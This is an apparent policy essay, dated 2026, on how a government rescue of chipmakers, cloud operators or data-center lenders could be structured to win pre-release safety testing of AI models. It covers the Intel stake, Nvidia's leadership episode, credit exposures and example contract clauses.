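Very little of this was new public money. The government had already awarded Intel $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS and Science Act but had not yet paid them, and the other $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military. The agreement turned both into payments for shares.

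The government accepted a passive role. It got no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also gave up its rights to recover the $2.2 billion Intel had received in earlier grants or to share in the resulting profits. Intel later said that the new terms had also removed project milestones from its grant agreement. The government gained shares that might rise in value, but it lost some of its means of making Intel build what it had promised.

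One term, however, was meant to discourage Intel from selling its manufacturing business. The government received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. It can use them within five years, but only if Intel's ownership of that business falls below 51 percent. Using them would shrink the other shareholders' stakes.

A government rescuing a lab could copy this idea. If the lab released a model before testers had finished, the government could buy a further 5 percent of the company very cheaply. This threat would be more believable than a threat to demand repayment of an entire loan, because carrying it out would punish shareholders without bankrupting the lab. Buying the shares wouldn't undo the release, though, and a lab racing a competitor might accept the penalty.

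A similar stake in Nvidia would cost far more than the one in Intel. Nvidia paid an average of about $210 a share to buy back its own stock in the quarter to July 2026. At that price, 10 percent of the company would cost roughly $507 billion. Nvidia's founder has no special voting shares, so the government would at least get votes in proportion to its holding, unlike at Meta or Anthropic. It would still be a minority shareholder in a company that doesn't develop the leading labs' models. President Trump has shown interest in federal stakes in AI companies, but in August 2025 Treasury Secretary Bessent played down the idea of a stake in Nvidia because the company didn't need financial support.

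### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

In November 2026 the Trump administration became involved in choosing Nvidia's chief executive, although Nvidia did not need a rescue. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 and left the board, according to Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026). News reports had described extramarital relationships, including one with a businesswoman whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board had opened an investigation four days before he resigned and said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised Nvidia's secrets or national security.

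When Nvidia reported its results on November 17, the board's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the directors had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and didn't intend to reinstate him, according to El Ocho's *Nvidia restituyó a Jensen Huang como CEO tras aceptar su renuncia*. By November 23 they had voted unanimously to reinstate him. The board said input from the US government had left it confident that Huang posed no national security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*.

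Trump had publicly supported Huang's return and afterward said he had played a key role in it (Outlook India's *I’m Going To Be A Better CEO*). Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026) said Huang had returned "at Trump's insistence". But PRO TV Chișinău's *Răsturnare de situație la Nvidia!* reported that employees, shareholders and business partners had also pressed the board. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent on the day of the announcement, so the directors had a strong financial reason to change their minds. It is impossible to say whether they would have done so without Trump. The administration could, however, give an official view on whether Huang was a security risk, which no investor could do.

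Even if Trump's support was decisive, the episode is weak evidence that this kind of influence would make AI safer. The administration helped decide who runs Nvidia, and lawmakers from both parties opposed the result. The reported decision added no new checks on customers and did not require anyone to report where chips went.

Congress can also question executives, and on December 3 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang for more than three hours. He acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China, though he had said in November 2025 that the company had found no diversion. He told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government would have to work together. He also said he had found no proof that Megaspeed, which is under investigation, had smuggled chips. The businesswoman in the news reports had been one of Megaspeed's executives.

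The questioning had limits. Huang said he had learned of Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed some time after Teter imposed it, but couldn't recall when. House members who had interviewed him in private two days earlier complained that he often said he didn't know or remember, and they said Teter's testimony contradicted his, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). An inspector with a standing right to read Nvidia's sales records wouldn't have to rely on anyone's memory. Either rescue terms or an ordinary law could create that right.

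### Export licensing and other existing powers

The government already has more power over Nvidia's foreign sales than a 10 percent stake would give it. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required licenses to export the most advanced AI chips to China. It can refuse a license, limit the number of chips or set conditions on who may use them. A company can usually ignore a minority shareholder without consequence, but it risks criminal penalties if it ignores the export rules. The government also keeps its licensing powers after a company repays a loan.

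Licensing can even bring the government income, as owning shares can. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for licenses. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. Both arrangements gave the government a financial reason to want more exports, even though its officials are supposed to judge whether those exports are safe. Shares in Nvidia would create a similar conflict for as long as the government held them.

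Congress could also require location checks without a rescue. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require them for the advanced chips that export controls cover. It would also make exporters tell the government when they learned that someone had diverted a chip. A rescue agreement would bind only Nvidia, while a law like this would also apply to its American competitors, so customers couldn't avoid the checks by buying from one of them.

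A rescue could add more to the government's influence at home than abroad, because export rules generally don't decide which American companies get chips for domestic use. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has let presidents require companies to fill defense orders first, but using it to ration chips among commercial labs would invite lawsuits. A rescued Nvidia could instead agree to publish its rules for allocating chips and give officials its domestic sales records each month. Those records would show which companies were preparing to train much larger models, possibly a year before training began.

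## Rescuing the lenders and bondholders who finance data centers

Lenders gain from most of the rescues considered so far, because a rescued company uses much of the money to pay its debts. A government could also help them directly by lending to them, buying their loans and bonds, or guaranteeing the debt they hold. Direct help could calm the credit markets quickly, but it would normally give the government no say over AI models. If the government cheaply bought loans secured by chips, though, it might end up owning the chips.

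### Who holds the debt

Private-credit funds have supplied much of the money for CoreWeave's chips. Magnetar Capital and a Blackstone fund led a $2.3 billion loan in 2023, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle, BlackRock and others lent another $7.5 billion in 2024, and Blackstone's credit and insurance arm anchored the $8.5 billion loan of March 2026. Blackstone and BlackRock have also joined Nvidia's $500 billion lending effort, along with Apollo, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, according to Lindholm's *Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs, KKR to mobilize over $500bn* (2026). A rescue of AI's lenders would therefore help some of the world's largest investment firms.

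In October 2026 Carlyle estimated that private credit might have to supply about $1 trillion for AI computing, more than half of what the private credit industry now manages. The $1 trillion is a forecast of what borrowers may need, not what the funds already hold. Carlyle urged lenders to limit their exposure before construction speeds up further. Mark Jenkins, who runs its credit and insurance business, said that nobody yet knew which companies would end up with the profits from AI, according to 金融界's *凯雷警告：私募信贷争抢AI基建万亿融资，集中度风险恐重演软件贷款危机* (2026). Carlyle's warning deserves some weight because the firm makes these loans itself.

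Insurers invest in the funds and also buy debt directly. US life insurers have about 35 percent of their balance sheets in private lending, according to an IMF figure in Cyprus Mail's *Investors pull funds from private credit as tech markets wobble* (2026). That figure covers all private loans, and the share that went to data centers is unknown. Lucas reported in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (2026) that by June 2026 American insurance regulators were examining the credit risk of insurers' data-center investments.

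Bond funds mostly hold the debt of the largest companies. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Many people with an ordinary bond fund in their retirement account probably own some of these bonds.

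Banks lend too, but they often pass the risk to others. *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Barclays was trying to buy default protection from insurers on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt. If it succeeds, Barclays will still appear to be the lender, but a public guarantee of those loans would mainly protect the insurers.

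The last group buys securities backed by data-center rents. A developer pools the rents from finished buildings and sells claims on them in slices, and holders of the safest slice are paid first. Callanan and Seligson (2025) report in *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* that insurers and pension funds are among the buyers. They counted at least $175 billion of US credit deals related to data centers by mid-December 2025. Asset-backed securities were a small part of that, at about $13.3 billion by early November, according to New York Times figures quoted in *AI Data Center Boom Carries Huge Default and Demand Risks* on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Blackstone was preparing a $3.46 billion mortgage-backed deal for 10 data centers, more than all such deals raised in 2024.

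### Three ways to help the holders

In a hypothetical example, a credit fund holds data-center loans with a face value of $1 billion. Investors have become nervous, so the loans would now sell for $800 million.

| Method | What the fund gets | What the public risks | What the borrower newly promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank lends against the loans | $640 million in cash, to repay later | Loss if the loans turn out to be worth less than $640 million | Nothing |
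| Government buys the loans at the market price | $800 million | Loss if the loans recover less than $800 million | Nothing |
| Government guarantees the loans | Loans worth about $1 billion again | Whatever the borrower fails to repay | Nothing, unless it signs a separate agreement |

Lending is the most cautious method. The central bank lends less than the collateral is worth, so the fund's investors take the first losses. The Federal Reserve ran such a program in 2009 and again in 2020, but its loans were non-recourse, meaning a borrower could give up its collateral instead of repaying. If the fund did this when its collateral was worth only $500 million, the public would lose $140 million.

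Since 2010, US law has required the Fed to do its emergency lending through programs open to a broad range of borrowers, with the Treasury secretary's approval. The Fed can't set up a program to save a single failing company. The 2020 program also excluded mortgage-backed securities that depended on a single borrower, which would probably have ruled out a deal like Blackstone's. A guarantee for CoreWeave's bonds alone would probably have to come from the Treasury, with money from Congress.

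### The Fed's bond purchases in 2020

On March 23, 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of the economy, the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. Companies could soon borrow much more easily, although the Fed didn't buy anything until May. It started with shares in bond funds, and in June it began buying the bonds of hundreds of individual companies, including Apple and AT&T. At its peak the portfolio was worth only about $14 billion, and the Fed had sold all of it by the end of August 2021.

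The Fed bought the individual bonds from dealers, so Apple received no money and didn't sign an agreement with the Fed. The Fed had the same rights as any other owner of an Apple bond. It was owed interest and repayment, and it could hold Apple to the few promises the company had made when it first sold the bonds. It could not have required Apple to change a product or delay a launch.

The Fed's Main Street Lending Program, by contrast, supported new bank loans to small and mid-sized businesses, and borrowers had to accept limits on dividends, share buybacks and executive pay. The government could set those terms because the companies had applied for the money. Another 2020 program offered to buy new bonds directly from large companies, which would have let officials bargain with them, but no company used it. Once the Fed had promised to buy bonds in the market, large companies could borrow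 from private investors without applying for government help.

That could happen again with AI companies. A promise to buy hyperscalers' bonds would let them borrow and build more cheaply, which would give them even less reason to accept a direct loan that required safety tests.

The 2020 rules would also exclude the companies under the most strain. The Fed bought individual bonds only if they matured within five years and the company had been investment grade just before the program began. Oracle's shorter-term bonds would qualify today, but CoreWeave's would not because they are rated junk.

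### What a guarantee would be worth to CoreWeave's bondholders

In June 2026 CoreWeave sold $1.25 billion of unsecured notes due in 2032. By October 14 their price had fallen from 100 cents on the dollar to 75, according to Protos (2026). If a government guarantee restored them to full value, the holders would gain

$1.25 billion × (1.00 − 0.75) = $312.5 million

or roughly $0.31 billion. The price is approximate. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Flashes Red Again* cites Bloomberg for a price below 80 cents on the same day, and at 80 cents the gain would be $250 million. In November the notes yielded more than 16 percent, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, which implies a price of about 76 cents or slightly less.

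A federal guarantee may make the notes worth more than face value, because they pay 9.625 percent interest and the guarantee would make that interest nearly as safe as a Treasury bond's. If Treasury bonds yielded 5 percent, a note with every payment guaranteed would be worth about $1.22 per dollar of face value, unless CoreWeave could redeem it early. At that price, the holders would gain nearly $590 million.

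Much of that gain could go to investors who bought the notes after the price fell. A hedge fund that paid 75 cents on the dollar in October would make a 33 percent profit if the notes returned to full value. Anyone who had sold default insurance on CoreWeave would also benefit.

The government could charge for the guarantee, but it would struggle to find a price that suited both taxpayers and bondholders. On November 25, private insurance on $1.25 billion of debt cost about $164 million a year, at a spread of 1,314 basis points. A government guarantee at that price would be worth little to the bondholders, and if the government charged much less, taxpayers would be giving them the difference.

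### What the lenders could offer in return

A government that pays on the guarantee normally takes over the bondholders' claim on the company. Since CoreWeave's 2032 notes have no collateral, the government would be repaid only after the secured lenders. It would have no right to inspect CoreWeave's customers, let alone the models they train.

The lenders could usefully promise to disclose how much they have lent against AI projects, wait longer for repayment, or share any later profits with taxpayers. The government could also make Carlyle's advice a condition of rescue and limit how much of each rescued fund could go to AI. That might slow data center construction, which matters to anyone worried about the pace of AI development. But the limit would affect every project that needed credit, whether it served a careful lab, a careless one or a hospital.

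The lenders couldn't offer a say in safety testing unless borrowers agreed to it in new loans.

The 2008 rescue of the insurer American International Group (AIG) shows how differently a government can treat a company and its creditors. The government received a stake of nearly 80 percent in AIG. The New York Fed then helped settle many of AIG's contracts with banks at full value, without getting concessions from the banks.

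### Forced sales, pensions and insurance policies

The best argument for helping lenders is that their losses could hurt people who have never invested in AI. Bloomberg Opinion's *The Credit Hazard Lurking in Your Retirement Funds* describes how this could happen at American life insurers. In 2023, the insurers held more than $2.5 trillion of assets that are hard to sell, about 37 percent of their total. By 2024, they had also borrowed more than $400 billion on short terms, so their creditors could demand a lot of cash quickly.

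If an insurer lost money on data-center debt, customers might worry about its solvency and cash in their policies. Few buyers would want the insurer's private loans at short notice, so it would sell its good bonds and shares instead. Those sales would reduce the value of the same securities for everyone else who owned them, and the insurer would stop making new loans. Some of its customers would be retirees who never chose it, because it took over their former employer's pension plan.

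A central bank could stop this run on retirement savings by lending against the assets that the insurer couldn't sell. The insurer could then pay its customers without selling its good bonds. If the loans were sound, the public might get all its money back. Protecting retirement savings is a respectable reason for a rescue, even though it would give the government no influence over AI safety.

The argument is much stronger for lending to sound insurers than for guaranteeing CoreWeave's notes, because most of what noteholders would gain from a guarantee would do nothing to prevent a forced sale. The government can also protect policyholders without saving an insurer's owners. Every US state has a guaranty association that covers policies when a life insurer fails, usually up to at least $250,000 for an annuity, and Congress could raise that limit temporarily.

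### How large the danger is

According to official evidence, the risk is limited but growing fast. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* judged that AI companies' debt was still relatively modest at the start of the year. Hyperscalers accounted for only 3 percent of outstanding investment-grade debt in US dollars, and AI companies for about 1 percent of a leading index of junk bonds. But AI companies then issued 41 percent of new US junk bonds in the first half of 2026, excluding refinancing. The Bank also cited an OECD estimate that AI's share of private credit rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025.

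The Bank's staff modeled an AI crash in which US share prices fell by 45 percent over six quarters and the extra yield on corporate debt rose by 3.5 percentage points. British output fell by 2.2 percentage points, about half of that because of the higher cost of credit. The damage was within the range of earlier stress tests that British banks had withstood. This is fairly good evidence that a crash wouldn't make British banks fail, but it doesn't cover American insurers or private-credit funds.

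In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee was more worried about connections between lenders and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", but it found that spillovers between markets had been limited. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reported that some credit funds had become more selective about data-center deals, and that the Bank had warned that trouble at one company could make it harder to finance similar projects.

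Many of the lenders also don't need to sell quickly. In March 2026 Barclays analysts argued that private credit was unlikely to cause sudden mass selling, because pension funds, endowments, insurers and other long-term investors hold most of it (Jose, *Private credit poses limited systemic risk to broader financial markets despite strains*). They expected losses to appear slowly, through lower payouts and discounted sales. In a separate analysis, Barclays thought investors' fears about US life insurers were overdone. Barclays is not neutral, since it has its own data-center loans to protect, but the structure of the funds gives its view some support.

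In the first quarter of 2026, investors in Carlyle's Tactical Private Credit Fund asked to withdraw about 15.7 percent of their shares, and the fund capped withdrawals at 5 percent, according to Finance News Network's *Carlyle Fund Sees Major Investor Exodus*. The fund managed just over $7 billion, so it had to pay out roughly $350 million instead of $1.1 billion. The cap made investors wait, but the fund didn't have to sell its loans in a hurry. A government rescue would also have prevented a hurried sale, but at public expense.

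New buyers also have money, so the market doesn't currently need a rescue. Funds that lend directly to companies raised a record $129 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Reuters report. When CoreWeave's bonds fell in October, James Martin, a credit strategist at the Japanese bank SMBC, said investors were still willing to finance data centers but wanted higher returns on unfinished ones.

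Insurers are harder to assess. Several large European insurers have little at stake. Zurich has about 5 percent of its portfolio in private credit, and Munich Re has about 1 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Zurich Sees No Decline in $10 Billion Private Credit Portfolio* (2026). The 35 percent figure for American life insurers is much higher, but it may be based on a broader definition of private lending.

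If an insurer had 35 percent of its assets in private loans, a tenth of those loans financed AI, and the AI loans lost 30 percent of their value, the insurer would lose roughly 1 percent of its assets. An insurer whose own capital equaled 8 percent of its assets would lose about an eighth of that capital, a painful loss but one it could survive. If half of its private loans financed AI, the same fall in value would wipe out about two-thirds of its capital. The danger therefore depends largely on whether a few insurers have concentrated their lending in AI, which cannot be determined from public data.

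The Bank of England is testing how a shock would spread through private markets and expects to publish its final report in early 2027, according to its *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*. That report should provide better evidence. Until then, a government has a reasonable case for preparing an emergency lending program but a poor one for guaranteeing particular AI debts.

### Buying loans to take over the chips

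In a strategy called "loan to own", investors buy a troubled company's secured debt at a discount. If the company defaults, they can take the assets securing it instead of waiting for repayment. A government could do the same with a loan backed by AI chips and customer contracts.

The government would need to buy debt that gives it a claim on chips. CoreWeave's 2032 notes are cheap, but they have no collateral, so buying all of them for about $940 million would not give the government a claim on any chips. The delayed-draw loans do have such a claim, but CoreWeave's most recent one attracted far more orders than it needed, so its lenders have little reason to sell at a discount. Debt with a claim on chips would probably become cheap only if a major customer stopped paying or seemed likely to.

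Suppose a CoreWeave subsidiary owes $3 billion on a loan that trades at 60 cents on the dollar. Whoever holds more than half of a loan can usually direct the agent that acts for all its lenders, so the government would need to buy just over $1.5 billion of the debt, at a cost of about $900 million. The price might be higher, because other lenders would ask for more once they learned who was buying. Many loan agreements also let a borrower refuse new lenders until it defaults.

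The government can't take anything until the borrower defaults by missing a payment or breaking another important term. If the customer recovers and the subsidiary repays the loan, the government collects $1.5 billion on its $900 million investment but never owns the chips.

**Foreclosure.** After a default, the lenders could sell the chips or take over the shares of the subsidiary that owns them. In a sale, they can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash. Taking the shares is often better because it keeps the chips and the customer contract together, although the contract might let the customer cancel if the owner changes.

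**A bankruptcy plan.** If the subsidiary files for chapter 11 bankruptcy first, foreclosure stops. The government could then propose a plan that gives the lenders ownership of the subsidiary in exchange for their debt. The lenders as a group accept the plan if more than half of those voting, holding at least two-thirds of the debt voted, vote for it. Buying two-thirds of the loan at 60 cents on the dollar would cost the government $1.2 billion. Buying just over one-third, for about $600 million, would let it block other plans but not impose its own. A court would also have to approve the plan, and the other lenders would own part of the reorganized subsidiary.

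### What the government could do with the machines

If the customer were still paying, the government would have to honor the existing contract. It would collect rent and could see the same billing and power records as any other operator, but it couldn't add a safety test until the contract ended.

The government would have more leverage over a customer that had fallen behind on its rent. A lab in the middle of a long training run would lose time if it had to move, so the government could offer lower rent in return for early access to the finished model. The lab might well agree, particularly during a chip shortage. In a rescue of lenders, officials could negotiate directly with a lab only in this situation, and only until the lab found other machines.

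If the customer had gone, the government could choose new ones. It could rent only to developers that let outsiders test their models, lend machines to universities, or give them to CAISI, which could then test models without relying on a lab's own computers. To run the chips, though, the government would need a building, electricity and engineers, and the landlord might be a creditor too. The chips would also be a few years old by then. Quartz (2026) describes chip-backed loans as a collateral problem because the hardware loses value as new generations arrive. The chips' age would matter less for testing models than for training the largest ones.

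The government would control only the machines, because customers' models and data don't belong to the operator and so aren't part of the lenders' collateral. A lab could take its model elsewhere, as with any rescue of a cloud operator.

A lender could foreclose on a model only if a lab had borrowed money and pledged the model as collateral. OpenAI had no debt in June 2026, so its models are not exposed to foreclosure. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, arranged a $32 billion debt deal in November 2026 to pay for access to chips, according to Bloomberg. Those lenders presumably have a claim on the chips and the payments for them, not on Grok. Even if a government seized a lab's model files, it could only keep, sell or delete them.

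## Writing rescue terms that reach the labs when the money goes elsewhere

A government that rescues a cloud operator, a chipmaker or a lender still needs a promise from the labs if it wants to influence their models. A lab will make that promise only if the rescue provides something it wants, so officials should start drafting the terms from what that might be.

### From a lab's decision to a signed contract

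Officials should first name the decision they want to change. The Stelco dispute suggests that they should then ask for a specific promise, such as not releasing a model until government testers have had it for 60 days.

A rescue contract could easily improve on the existing federal arrangement, which is weak. An executive order of June 2, 2026, lets developers of models with advanced hacking abilities choose whether to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order also forbids a mandatory licensing or preclearance system. A lab's lawyers might argue that a rescue term that lets testers block a release amounts to preclearance, so the president should amend the order before negotiations begin.

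Officials then need to find the contract that connects the rescued company to the lab. For a cloud operator, this is the agreement to supply the lab with computing power. A lender usually has a contract only with the operator, so its terms have to be included in both the loan and the supply agreement, and either the operator or the lab can refuse them. The best time to ask is when the lab needs something under the supply agreement, such as the completion of a building or a contract extension.

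A flow-down clause makes the rescued company put the government's requirement into its own contracts. These clauses are common in government purchasing, where a main contractor has to pass certain rules on to its subcontractors, and a subcontractor that refuses loses the work. A lab, however, is the operator's customer, so an operator that insists on the clause may lose the lab's business.

For a new data center, the central clause might read:

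> The Operator shall not supply capacity in the Data Center to any developer of Covered Models that has not signed the Testing Agreement. The Testing Agreement applies to every Covered Model that the developer or its affiliates train, wherever they train it.

The contract would define a covered model by the computing power used to train it, its abilities, or both. The words "wherever they train it" matter most because without them, a lab could use the rescued data center to answer customers' questions and train its next model somewhere else.

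The lab should sign the testing agreement directly with the government. If the lab's promise appeared only in the operator's contract, the government might have to rely on the operator to enforce it, and few operators would want to sue a lab that is their largest customer. A direct agreement can also continue after the lab's lease ends.

The government should release its support in stages. It could guarantee the first construction loan once the lab has signed, and each later loan once testers confirm that the lab has given them the access it promised. But the lab needs the government less as the building nears completion, so officials could also ask it to place a deposit with a third party at the start. They could then deduct a fixed sum for each missed test, which would punish the lab without hurting the lenders.

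The agreement also has to name the inspectors and specify their access. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a way to count testing that takes this into account:

Weighted testing hours = hours × independence × access

Under the formula, a thousand hours by fully independent testers count as 1,000 if they can examine the model's internals, but as 200 if they can only send it questions. Mehta describes the access weights as illustrative, and more hours don't prove that a model is safe. Still, the formula shows why a clause promising "1,000 hours of government testing" could mean very little.

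Mehta also warns that finding a risk doesn't ensure anyone acts on it. The contract should specify who receives a worrying result, how many days the lab has to answer, and who can delay the release in the meantime. The lab might lose part of its deposit if it delivers a document late. If it refused access altogether, the government could stop guaranteeing new loans and ask a court to block the release.

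### A guarantee for an operator whose largest customer is a lab

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator needs to borrow $10 billion to finish a data center. Private lenders want 12 percent interest, which the operator can't afford, but they would accept 6 percent with a government guarantee. A lab wants to rent the whole building for five years at $4 billion a year. The government will guarantee the loan if the lab gives testers 60 days with each major model before release.

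If the lab refuses, it can get the same computing power from another provider nine months later, at 5 percent higher rent. Waiting would cost it $300 million a month in lost profit, or $2.7 billion in all, and the higher rent would cost $1 billion over five years. The lab would therefore be $3.7 billion better off in the new data center, before counting the cost of the government's terms.

The lab expects to release ten major models in those five years. It can do some of its own checks during the 60 days, so the rule delays each release by only about 30 days. Each delay costs $200 million, and security and staff add another $200 million in all. The lab accepts the total cost of $2.2 billion and signs.

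In general, it should sign if

W + H + B ≥ T

where W is the cost of waiting for another provider, H is the extra rent that provider would charge, B is any discount the operator offers, and T is the cost of the terms.

| Market for computing power | Wait elsewhere | W | H | B | Total benefit of staying | Cost of terms | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 9 months | $2.7 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $3.7 billion | $2.2 billion | Signs |
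| Moderate shortage | 4 months | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion | Could go either way |
| Slump | 1 month | $0.3 billion | $0 | $0 | $0.3 billion | $2.2 billion | Moves |
| Slump, with a discount | 1 month | $0.3 billion | $0 | $2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.2 billion | Just signs |

An operator is most likely to need a rescue in a slump, and to get the lab's signature then, the government has to let some of its support reach the lab as lower rent. The guarantee saves the operator $600 million a year in interest while the full loan is outstanding. If the operator passes on $400 million of that to the lab each year, the lab gets its $2 billion discount and the operator pays the equivalent of 10 percent interest, which it might be able to afford.

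The lab would also accept the terms for slightly more than $2.2 billion in cash instead of the discount, without any guarantee. If the operator had a 50 percent chance of defaulting and lenders would recover half their money, the government could expect to lose $2.5 billion on the guarantee. A government that wanted only the tests should therefore pay the lab directly. The guarantee makes sense if the government also has a good reason to want the data center finished.

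### Taking computing time as payment

The government could avoid needing the lab's signature by taking computing time from the operator as its fee for the guarantee. CAISI could use that time to test models, and universities could use it for safety research.

A fee of 2 percent a year on the $10 billion guarantee would come to $200 million a year. The government would get 8 to 10 megawatts of computing capacity for that at the rate CoreWeave's long-term customers pay, which is $20 million to $25 million a year for each megawatt. That would run 4,000 to 5,000 chips if each used 2 kilowatts, including cooling. Five thousand chips of the kind in the earlier workload-reporting example would take about 600 days to perform the 10^26 operations in Biden's reporting threshold. The government would have plenty of computing power for tests and experiments, but too little to train a model that could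 compete with the labs' best.

It could test any model with public files without asking permission. To test a closed model, it would still need the lab's cooperation, and the machines alone would give it no say over a release.

The contract should specify the type of chip, because the operator might otherwise hand over its oldest ones. It should also run for a fixed number of years, so the government can keep using the chips even if the operator repays the loan early. The government should have a claim on the chips themselves, in case the operator abandons the contract in bankruptcy.

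The testing agreement is the better choice during a shortage, because the lab has a strong reason to sign. In a slump, computing time is easier to obtain. The government should still check whether it could rent the machines for less than the guarantee is likely to cost.

### How the terms could fail

| Failure | Early sign | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Creditors get paid before anyone agrees to the terms | Officials promise full support while the lab is still negotiating | Provide only a short loan until the lab signs |
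| The borrower repays early | It starts asking private lenders to refinance the loan | Make the testing agreement run to a fixed date |
| Work moves to providers outside the agreement | The lab uses the rescued data center less but releases larger models | Cover all the lab's largest models, wherever it trains them |
| The inspector lacks staff | Reviews start late, or testers keep asking for extensions | Set aside money for inspectors before the rescue begins |

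The money in the 2023 Silicon Valley Bank rescue went first to creditors, in this case the bank's depositors. Regulators took over the bank on a Friday. By Sunday evening they had guaranteed every deposit, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit, as the Open Markets Institute recounts. The government's deposit insurer then absorbed an estimated $20 billion of losses when it sold the bank's business. The depositors, many of them technology companies and their investors, had a full guarantee before officials could have asked for anything in return.

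A cloud operator can usually wait longer for a rescue than a bank can, because its customers can't drain its assets over a weekend as depositors can. The government could lend it enough for a month's wages and electricity while the lab and the lenders negotiate. In the car industry's crisis, the government first gave General Motors and Chrysler $25 billion. When their condition worsened, it lent them more as part of court-supervised restructurings that took only weeks.

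An agreement signed on time can still fail if it is badly drafted. The 2008 financial rescue law banned new severance deals for senior executives but left existing ones in force, so GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, could leave with $20 million. A flow-down clause that applied only to new customer contracts would leave the same gap, because the largest labs may not need a new contract for years.

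Staffing could be the hardest problem to fix quickly. Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can compel labs to report AI incidents. A contract could require one lab to report them, but the agency would still need people who could judge the reports. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (June 2026) argued that the administration had undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI by gutting agencies.

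The government has since begun hiring for cybersecurity. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reported in November that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was dropping hiring limits and planned to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff, then at least 400 more. If the agency hires them, some could inspect how labs protect their model files. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires different experts.

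### Help that arrives without a contract

A company that gets public help through a law or a regulator's letter may never have to sign anything. In November 2026, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer claimed in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that the AI industry was already receiving such help. Using Block's categories, they described an energy permitting bill as a covert bailout and linked it to cybersecurity liability limits and looser treatment of data-center debt.

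The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up approvals for energy and infrastructure projects. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1 and sent it to President Trump, who supports it, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. Senator Ed Markey called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data-center permits. But Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) reported that clean energy companies, fossil fuel companies and labor unions had all pushed for it, while the major AI companies avoided public statements.

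The main dispute for electricity customers is who pays for new power lines and power plants. Pearce (2026), in *Would federal BAAJA permitting reforms require data center developers to pay*, found that before work began, data-center owners and operators would have to commit to covering these costs, which they would owe even if the site closed. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer reply that utilities need only "reasonable financial assurances" of getting the money back, often from a shell company with few other assets.

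Both accounts can be right, because a commitment to pay protects other customers only if the company that makes it can pay. If a utility spends $500 million on a power line for a special-purpose vehicle that then goes bankrupt, other customers may have to cover the loss. A parent company's guarantee or a cash deposit would prevent that, so the risk to other customers depends largely on what regulators accept as "reasonable".

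If the data centers survive, the bill should make the industry pay more for the grid. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the bill could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers, $35 billion more than they might otherwise pay. Faster permits are valuable to AI companies, but "bailout" poorly describes a bill that helps many industries and charges data centers more. The word would fit better if weak assurances left households paying the costs of failed developers.

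The claim about cybersecurity is harder to judge because accounts of the policy differ. On November 12, members of the White House's AI task force recommended that agencies limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reports that an unnamed official told Bloomberg the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, says the relief would benefit companies whose defenses AI attacks had overwhelmed. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say the policy protects the models' developers.

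If it covers only victims, it does little for the labs' finances. If it also covers labs whose models carry out attacks, it resembles the protection nuclear companies received in 1957, though with no public money behind it. It is also only a recommendation to agencies, and wouldn't by itself stop a victim from suing. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. The government may now be giving up much of that threat in exchange for reports it can't require. A better bargain would protect a lab only after it had filed a full report and let inspectors check the repair.

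The critics have a stronger case about the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On July 29 its staff agreed that securities backed by data centers fall outside the legal definition of an asset-backed security. Sponsors of these deals no longer have to keep 5 percent of the risk, and they are exempt from detailed disclosure rules and a one-year ban on certain conflicts of interest, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Releases Guidance on Data Center Securitizations* (2026). The sponsor of a $1 billion deal previously had to keep about $50 million of the risk.

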